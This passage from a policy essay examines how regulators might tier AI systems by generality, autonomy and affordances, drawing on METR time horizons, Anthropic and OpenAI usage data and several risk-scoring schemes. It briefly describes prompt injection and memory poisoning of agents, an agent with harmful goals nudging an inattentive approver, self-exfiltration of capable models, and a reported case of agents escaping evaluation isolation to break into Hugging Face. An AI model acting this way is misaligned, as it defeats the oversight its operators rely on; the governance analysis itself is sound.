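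A general system can also help people use specialised tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says scientific novices are currently unlikely to use such tools successfully, because they lack the scientific knowledge and programming skill. A general-purpose system could take a request in plain language, choose and program the right tool, and explain the results.

The other argument is that nobody can list a general system's dangerous uses in advance. If Morris and colleagues are right that its tasks can't all be listed, the harmful ones can't be either, and a rule that covers only known dangers will miss some. Generality is even more worrying in a system that is also highly autonomous and intelligent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three.

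Both arguments assume­ that the system is also competent, because breadth without skill would be of little use to an attacker.

### A protein model and a weak chatbot

ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It has no use outside biology, but Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could ease four of the seven steps in their chain. They present this as subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Even so, anyone can download the smallest version, and someone with the right training would not need a chatbot's help to use it.

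That version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about ten times the Commission's figure. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it still appears to fall outside the definition, because it produces protein sequences and not human language. A chatbot trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a broad range of text is likely to be a general-purpose model, according to one of the Commission's examples, even if it can explain only school-level biology. These rules would therefore impose duties on the chatbot's developer but not on ESM3's, although ESM3 is probably more useful to a trained biologist who wants to cause harm.

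Whether ESM3 is narrow depends on how one counts its tasks. It can generate new sequences, predict structures and identify functions, which could count as several tasks or as one, protein design. The Act does not specify whether breadth within a single field is enough to make a model general. Under one of its explanatory recitals, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training count as general, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Another recital lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs, which suggests that lawmakers had broader models in mind.

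Other readers classify ESM3 as general. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that protein sequences are a language, and that even if they were not, biological models could qualify through the Commission's exception for unusually broad models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 in the same "general-purpose" category as leading language models.

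Even a perfect measure of generality would not rank systems by danger. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. A duty triggered only by a high generality score could therefore begin too late.

Whether the weak chatbot counts as general depends on how well a system must do each task. The AI Act requires competence, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines set a minimum level. Nearly every chatbot is general if it only has to match an unskilled person, but far fewer systems qualify if they must match a skilled professional. Under the higher standard, most of the effort of classifying a system goes into measuring its performance.

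### Deciding who must look for dangers

Defenders of generality can accept all this and still use it for a more modest purpose, which is to decide which developers must search widely for dangers. The results of that search could then determine which safeguards they need. The developer of a chess program can foresee nearly everything the program will do, but a chatbot's developer can't, and so has reason to test whether the chatbot will help with weapons, hacking and fraud.

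This seems to be the best use of generality as a trigger. Mistakes at the boundary would matter less, because a weak chatbot that counts as general would face some extra tests and, if it did badly on them, few further duties. This use also fits the structure of the AI Act, which first classifies a model as general-purpose and then separately assesses whether it poses systemic risk.

Measuring generality does not solve the problem of narrow but dangerous tools. Their developers do not need to search as widely for dangers, since someone who builds a protein model already knows that the main ones are biological. A rule can name such fields directly, as the rescinded American executive order did by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The AI Act's criteria for designating models with systemic risk also mention biological sequences, but they apply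 only to models that already count as general-purpose.

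## Autonomy: how much a system does without a person

A system that can help with every step of a project may still need a person to start each step and check the result. Autonomy is the system's independence from that person. Researchers define it in different ways for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Defining AI Agents* treats autonomy as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision about how far an agent should work without its user.

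The ability to work alone is a property of the model and its software that testers can measure before release, while permission to work alone comes from a designer or user, who can change it in seconds. A single autonomy scale cannot accurately describe both a highly capable model with little permission and a crude program that sorts e-mail badly but is allowed to delete messages without asking.

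Some schemes merge ability and permission. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, from scripted chatbots to fully autonomous agents, each adding abilities such as memory, planning or reflection on past failures. It puts AutoGPT, an early agent that plans and uses tools in a loop, at Level 3. If its user had to approve every action, AutoGPT would have much less freedom but the same memory and planning, so it would presumably stay at Level 3.

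### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their levels on the user's role. To show that autonomy is a choice, they keep the model, its tools and its computer the same and change only how the user takes part. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | What the user can control |
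|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, finds reports and analyses data. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and it tells the user when it meets a paywall. | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
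| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the data and the report's format. It contacts the user only for things like passwords and sign-off. | Can approve, refuse or supply what the agent lacks |
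| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report without contacting the user. | Can read the activity logs and switch the agent off |

The boundaries between levels can be hard to apply. Before writing a report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm the choice. A product's name doesn't indicate its level either. Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator as a Level 2 agent, where the user is a collaborator.

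They do not treat a higher level as better. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and Level 4 suits work with many minor decisions. They suggest the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Possible exceptions are closed test environments and information so complex that a user's corrections would introduce errors.

### Autonomy in the Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues put performance and generality in one matrix and autonomy in a separate table, which has six levels based on the AI's role.

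| Level | AI's role | Example | AI likely to unlock it | Example of a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Typing in a text editor | None | None |
| 1 | Tool | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarising documents on request | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust in the AI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Training a chess player | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to AI personalities |
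| 4 | Expert | Leading scientific work with human guidance | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5 | Agent | Acting as an autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misaligned goals |

Greater capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy when it makes that way of working likely to succeed. People still choose which level to use, and Morris and colleagues expect less autonomy, or no AI at all, to remain preferable for some tasks. People can also give a weak system more autonomy than it can handle.

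*Levels of AGI* uses "consultant" for the AI's role at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at Level 3. A law that referred to "consultant-level" autonomy would have to specify which scheme it meant.

The top level is also flawed as a trigger because two definitions of it, read literally, would leave out a fully independent system with harmful goals, which is the system that most needs strict duties. Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 system can act in line with people's wishes without constant oversight and consult them when appropriate. Su and colleagues likewise include alignment with human values in their top level.

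These schemes descend from a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It ran from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it without consulting anyone. Morris and colleagues call such earlier scales computer-centric because they rank how much control a designer hands over to the computer.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would set the highest of their levels at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents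 could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment could invalidate it, in which case the developer would have to apply again.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as Level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

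This procedure partly measures ability again. An incompetent agent would fail when working alone and receive a low autonomy level, even if nothing made it stop and ask before acting. Since a certificate is supposed to limit independence, testers would also need to check that the agent waits when it should. They could withhold an approval and see whether the agent acts anyway.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the ability to work alone comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a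 curve to the results, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Extrapolating the same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 12 minutes, but METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. A safety rule would still have to choose a rate. A 50% rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not for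 a hospital that relies on every result.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

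A one-week horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model runs unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in a week, because METR times professionals who come to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

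Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Success was uneven even within software. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

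The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be between 17 and 92 hours. At the current doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so a safety duty triggered by a measured horizon could start about four months late.

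A model's estimated time horizon can also change when the tasks change. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase started a new tier, some tiers would be much harder to move between than others.

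Most of METR's tasks have answers that software can check, which leaves out much of what people mean by working independently. The November update therefore added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work tasks met its standard for an employee.

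### What one autonomy level hides

Company records show how well agents do work that people need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

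Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a rule called an agent autonomous when it finished at least half of its tasks unaided, these agents would easily qualify for monitoring but fall far short for serving code. An overall level based on the 46% figure would put them just below the threshold and hide this difference. The difference could matter for any threshold on automated AI research, since an agent might work unsupervised on one part of the process long before it could do the rest.

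The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise since March may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models. The figures also look low beside METR's: GPT-6 Astra reached about 50% on METR's week-long tasks, while OpenAI's agents fell short of 50% on research tasks of a few hours. The two are not directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the human effort and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. Real research is also messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy work. A regulator that set a threshold in hours would need to specify which set of tasks it used.

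A tier would also need to specify whether tasks completed with human help count. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The Rundown AI reported at the time that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had required human intervention. Counting those successes would therefore have more than doubled the success rate compared with counting only unassisted ones.

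Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of the work on a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude's ability could have grown a lot while its permissions changed little, and a single autonomy level could not record that difference.

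### How much autonomy people grant

To find out how much freedom people give agents, researchers have to study how the agents are used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It covers whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

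Claude Code worked independently for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so the researchers think that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it, along with the models' ability. They conclude that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

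By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can turn on a setting that approves everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. This complicates autonomy certificates, because the same agent can move up a level when its user changes a setting. A certificate would have to cover the most permissive setting available, or the developer would have to disable any setting it doesn't cover.

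Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction. The study did not measure how many harmful mistakes either group caught.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as searching for unknown software vulnerabilities.

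### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

The argument for linking autonomy to risk is that a person who checks an agent's work can stop mistakes before they do harm. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of a harmful error, independent of the others. Without checks, the chance of at least one harmful error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a person reviews every step and catches 90% of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. The same reasoning applies to an agent that pursues a goal its operators did not intend, as long as the reviewer can recognise what it is doing.

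The argument is stronger for longer tasks, because errors can build up over more steps. Su and colleagues add that independent agents are exposed to new kinds of attack. For example, someone could plant false information in an agent's memory, and it would influence later tasks. But their levels add memory and tools along with independence, so we can't tell from them how much of the extra risk comes from independence alone.

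Anthropic's study also scored actions for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for similar actions. These are some of the groups with the highest averages on one scale or the other:

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
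| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Some of these actions may have been simulations, and Anthropic suspects that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. Because the groups are extremes, they cannot show how closely risk and autonomy are correlated overall. They do show that an agent that only sends reminders can work almost alone and do little harm, and that an agent that handles chemicals can be dangerous even under close direction. Much of the difference comes from what the agent can access.

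#### Misuse with a person in charge

Human checks reduce risk only if the person wants to prevent harm. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software may plan the attack, request each piece of code and test every result. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the criminal is an operator and the agent is at Level 1, the lowest. These checks make the attack more dangerous, because the criminal corrects mistakes that would have made it fail.

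A trigger based on permission would therefore miss much deliberate misuse. This is a large gap, because Morris and colleagues expect most risk from today's kinds of system to come from what people do with them.

A trigger based on ability works better. An agent that can do a day's hacking unaided saves a criminal a day's work and may supply skills the criminal lacks. A criminal could also run several agents at once. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running together. But some misuse needs only a few good answers, such as advice on a step in making a weapon, which a model can give even if it can't finish any long task alone.

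#### Approval without reading

Approval can also be a formality. If the reviewer in the earlier example clicks "yes" almost automatically and catches only 10% of the errors, the chance of at least one harmful error is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. That is nearly as high as with no reviewer, although the agent still asks for approval at every step.

Feng and colleagues warn about such "rubber stamping" at Level 4, and say that an agent with harmful goals could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. In another of their examples, only the Level 5 agent can earn money on its own. If the Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from the user to do the same, the two are about equally risky, but a safety test that tested agents only without a user would rate the Level 4 agent as safer.

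Anthropic argues on similar grounds that governments should not require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and would rather the rules focus on whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its objection is still a good one. Its alternative is harder to enforce, however, because an inspector can check whether an agent asks for approval more easily than whether anyone is paying attention. Monitoring may also work better in programming than in other fields, because people can often run code to see if it works. In law or medicine, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it.

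A rule could instead require evidence that the checks work. Testers could plant harmful proposals among an agent's requests and count how many its usual reviewers reject. If the reviewers approved most of them, a regulator would have good reason to treat the agent as Level 5, even if it was certified as Level 4.

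## Affordances: what a system is connected to and allowed to do

Much of an agent's danger depends on what it can access, so some researchers would base audits partly on its affordances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, puts affordances near the centre of a plan for auditing AI. It starts with an AI system's effects on the world and traces their causes back through the system's behaviour, its affordances, its capabilities and propensities, and eventually the decisions of the company that trained it.

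### What a system could do, can do and could come to do

Sharkey and colleagues divide capabilities into three sets:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do if it had whatever affordances it needed.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

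A trained chatbot that nobody is running has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. In the paper's example of a reachable capability, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so it could find an online calculator to add them.

New affordances by themselves enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but not the absolute set. In practice, adding a tool can enlarge the absolute set too, because Sharkey and colleagues count a system's standing instructions and reference databases as part of the system, and a new tool often comes with instructions for using it. If those instructions are the manual for hacking software, the system may learn an attack that the model alone could not carry out. An auditor who reviews a new tool should therefore check for new skills as well as new access.

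The paper's broad idea of an affordance includes the number of people who can use a system, so opening a chatbot to the public increases its affordances even if the chatbot gains no tools. It also includes guardrails, which reduce affordances, and live interaction during training, which can give a system dangerous access before its release.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later Apollo report, separates affordances from permissions. In its terms, a company e-mail account would be an affordance, and authority to send messages from it would be a permission. The broader definition used here covers both, except permission to act without a person's approval, which belongs under autonomy.

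### One model in four settings

Suppose a company has a model that writes good software and persuasive letters, and first offers it through a chat window, where it can only return text. The model could deceive someone, draft a scam or explain a step in making a poison, but harm would follow only if a person believed the lie, sent the scam or mixed the chemicals. Sharkey and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system with only a single terminal might persuade researchers to give it internet access. Such a system would have small contextual capabilities but dangerously large reachable ones.

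The company then adds a code interpreter without internet access. The model can now run the programs it writes, read the error messages and try again. It could corrupt the files a user has loaded, or give a criminal malware it has already tested. Tools can also raise a model's measured skill. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for operating a computer, found that extra tools made most models more accurate and let them finish in fewer steps.

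With internet access and credentials, such as passwords and payment keys, the model can harm people who have never used it. It could delete a live database, publish private records or transfer money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites cases in which agents' mistakes wiped live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Internet access also exposes the model to attackers, who can plant instructions in web pages it reads. Stein points out that an agent can act on such instructions only if it has the tools to do so. Giving a model both a web browser and a payment tool is therefore more dangerous than giving it either one alone.

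Finally, the company runs many copies at once. If one copy has a 2% chance of getting a fraudulent payment past a bank's checks, the chance that at least one of 200 copies succeeds is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), provided their attempts are independent. Copies of one model probably fail in similar ways, which would lower that figure. Their similarity also means that one faulty update could make every copy misbehave on the same day. Some harms arise only when many agents act at once, such as thousands phoning an emergency line and blocking it. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

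All four products use the same weights, so a tier based on tests of the model alone would treat them as equally dangerous.

### Scoring an agent's access

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer organisations a questionnaire for agents they have built themselves. An assessor scores each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Most of them concern access and its consequences, such as the actions an agent can take, the systems it reaches, the sensitivity of its data, the routes by which data can leave and whether anyone can undo what it does. Others cover autonomy and memory. The scores determine the tier:

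| Tier | Condition | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the user can only observe | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | A kill switch, limits on behaviour, closer monitoring |
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs, basic human oversight |

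Apart from adjustments for autonomy, an agent's tier is its highest score. The average never affects the tier. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, and if any score is higher, the highest score determines the tier.

Liu and colleagues want the tiers to be this strict because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it is in the High tier because it handles regulated data. However, the tiers separate agents poorly as a result. Of the seven types of agent they score, four are High and none is Low. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is Medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

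The scores also depend on the assessor, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, yet in their illustrative profile they score these agents 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as read-only or advisory. A score of 3 means full authority to execute transactions. Correcting the score to 3 would alone move a payment agent from Medium to High.

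*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes another scheme, which gives every tool a weight. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed it for financial institutions, which already keep inventories of their statistical models.

| Kind of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Searching a data warehouse |
| Reads external data | 1 | Following market prices |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Writing a draft |
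| Makes irreversible changes | 5 | Sending a wire transfer |

The weights of an agent's tools add up to a tool score, T, with a maximum of 20. The risk score, R, combines this with the worst harm the agent could do, I, from 1 to 10, and its autonomy, A, from 1 to 5:

T = min(sum of the tool weights, 20)

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

One of their simulated agents executes trades with no human review. It has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13. Two irreversible tools, one reversible tool and one internal read-only tool would give that tool score. The agent's risk score is 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2, out of a possible 38. The middle tier starts at 15.2 and the strictest at 28.5, so the agent is in the strictest tier. It would be there even without tools, because impact and autonomy alone give it a score of 30.

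Capping the tool score at 20 stops harmless tools from dominating the result. Without the cap, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools would have a tool score of 30. With it, the indexer's risk score is 9.2 and it stays in the lightest tier. But four tools for irreversible actions also reach the cap, so a fifth tool of that kind adds nothing, and the four count the same as 40 tools for reading internal data.

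A bigger problem is that an agent needing approval for every action can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so it is always in the lightest tier, even if it can wire money abroad and the person approving its requests never reads them.

### What justifies the weights

The order of the weights makes sense, since a mistaken wire transfer is usually worse than a mistaken search. The ratios are harder to defend, because nothing in the scheme shows that an irreversible tool is ten times as risky as an internal read-only one, rather than three times or a thousand. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the cap as a design choice for their simulation and say that a real institution would calibrate it against operational data.

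Other researchers weight the same property differently. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores "skills", add-on packages that teach agents new tasks, on five dimensions from 0 to 3:

score = (2 × hijacking risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × spread of damage + 2 × chaining with other skills) / 2.7

This paper gives irreversibility one of its two lowest weights because irreversible actions make an attack worse but do not give an attacker a way in. That is reasonable for screening skills for malicious code, but a bank worried about losses could reasonably give irreversibility a high weight. A regulator that adopted either formula would also be adopting a judgment about which harm matters.

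The exact weights in a scoring formula may matter little for ranking, but tiers are more sensitive to them. *SkillVetBench* (2026) argues that moderate changes to its skill formula would leave the order of malicious skills largely intact, because skills that score high on one dimension tend to score high on the others. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) scored 13 open-source agents with two formulas that used different weights. The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. If labels carried duties, more than half of these agents could face different duties depending on the formula.

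Adding up tools also misses what they can do together. Suppose an agent can already e-mail anyone, and its owner then lets it read confidential customer records. The agent can now leak them, but in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula the new read-only tool adds only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, unless someone also revises the impact score. And a tool that controls a whole computer counts as one tool, although it can do the work of dozens. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a 2025 governance framework, would therefore classify agents by the kinds of action they can take, such as running code or changing permissions, instead of by their individual tools.

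Incident records, sorted by the access each agent had, would give the weights a firmer basis. Until such records exist, fixed rules for the worst combinations of access seem safer than a total score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach to individual actions. For example, a company might forbid an agent to send personal data outside the company without explicit approval, whatever the action's risk score. It would use the score only to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging.

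### The case for access as the trigger

Stein argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. A misaligned agent that can only analyse data might still deceive its user, but it cannot empty a bank account.

Access is also easier to inspect than skill, because an administrator can look up which accounts an agent can open, while tests can miss a dangerous skill. Dutta and Moharir built a standard inventory of an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. They made 33 changes to the inventories of their 13 agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified all 33. Many of these changes would leave the model untouched, so a review of the model alone would miss them.

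The perfect score shows that software can compare two lists, but not that the lists are true. Dutta and Moharir say their method depends on accurate declarations. Many existing agents would also be hard to check after an incident. Coding agents scored highest of the three types tested, averaging 34.6 out of 100 for how well investigators could reconstruct events.

The other advantage is that people can withdraw access. An administrator can cancel a password in a minute, while removing a skill from a trained model is much harder. Stix and colleagues favour limits on access partly because researchers still have a poor understanding of which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control. Even without settling that question, a company can ask whether an agent needs a tool for its task, list everything the tool would let the agent do, and block what it does not need. However, withdrawing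 access cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as making a payment or leaking a file.

### Access that the developer does not control

A developer can list a system's affordances at release, but the list soon goes out of date. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets anyone publish a tool for any compatible agent. According to *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of Stein's study, the number of public tools grew from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 46 to over 1,200. The AI company Cohere (2026) searched more directories in May 2026 and collected 696,291 tools.

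Users often connect AI systems to new tools before the developers do. Stein found that someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A tier based on the tools that either company supplied would have missed that connection. The tools are also becoming more powerful. Those that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since Stein could not see whether agents called the tools.

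Published weights are a harder case because each user decides what to connect the model to, and nobody can recall the copies. Theft has the same result. Sharkey and colleagues expect highly capable systems to attract more thieves and to be better at copying themselves out of a company's control, so capability and access may rise together at the top of the range. It is sensible to assume that somebody will eventually give a model outside its developer's control every available tool. Its access tier then depends on what it could do in principle, so measuring access separately adds little.

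A system can also gain more access than its operator intended while the operator is still running it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An inventory of intended access would have placed those agents in too low a tier. Sharkey and colleagues address this problem with two types of audit. A deployment audit checks whether a company plans to give a system too much access, and a security audit checks whether the system could get more than the company planned. A tier based on affordances needs both, but the security audit is much harder because it has to find routes that the company does not know about.

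The last objection is that a model can give dangerous advice without tools. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is dangerous even in a plain chat window, because the person can do the physical work and supply the laboratory. Defenders of affordances can correctly reply that public release is itself an affordance under Sharkey and colleagues' definition. But every popular chatbot has that affordance, including those that can't give useful help with weapons, so a regulator can't tell from a model's wide availability whether its answers are dangerous.

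### Duties for each change of access

Much of the trouble with changing access comes from assigning a tier only once, at release. Sharkey and colleagues instead want an audit of every proposal to expand a system's affordances. They would also release systems in stages, for example starting with trusted researchers and widening access only if the previous stage looked safe. Liu and colleagues likewise ask users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or setting change.

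Requiring a full audit for every new tool would be unworkable for a company whose staff connect tools every day. A rule could require audits only for changes that open a new route to harm, and rely on ordinary logs for the rest. Such changes might include the system's first tool that can write as well as read, its first irreversible action, its first connection outside the company, or a jump from ten copies to ten thousand. The rule would also have to cover combinations, such as access to confidential data together with any way to send it out.

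The duty should fall on whoever changes what a system is connected to or allowed to do. A model's developer decides whom to release it to and which tools to include. But a bank that connects the model to its payment system is the deployer, and it may be the only party that knows what the credentials allow, so it should be responsible for that connection. The developer would still have duties, because the bank cannot easily test the model for hidden skills or bad tendencies.

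This arrangement works best for organisations that a regulator can identify and inspect. A criminal who connects a downloaded model to a set of hacking tools will not report it. Regulators could watch public directories for the spread of risky tools, as Stein did for payments in a trial with British financial authorities, but they would see trends, not individual users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control changes in access, so any audit has to come before publication and assume that users will add tools.

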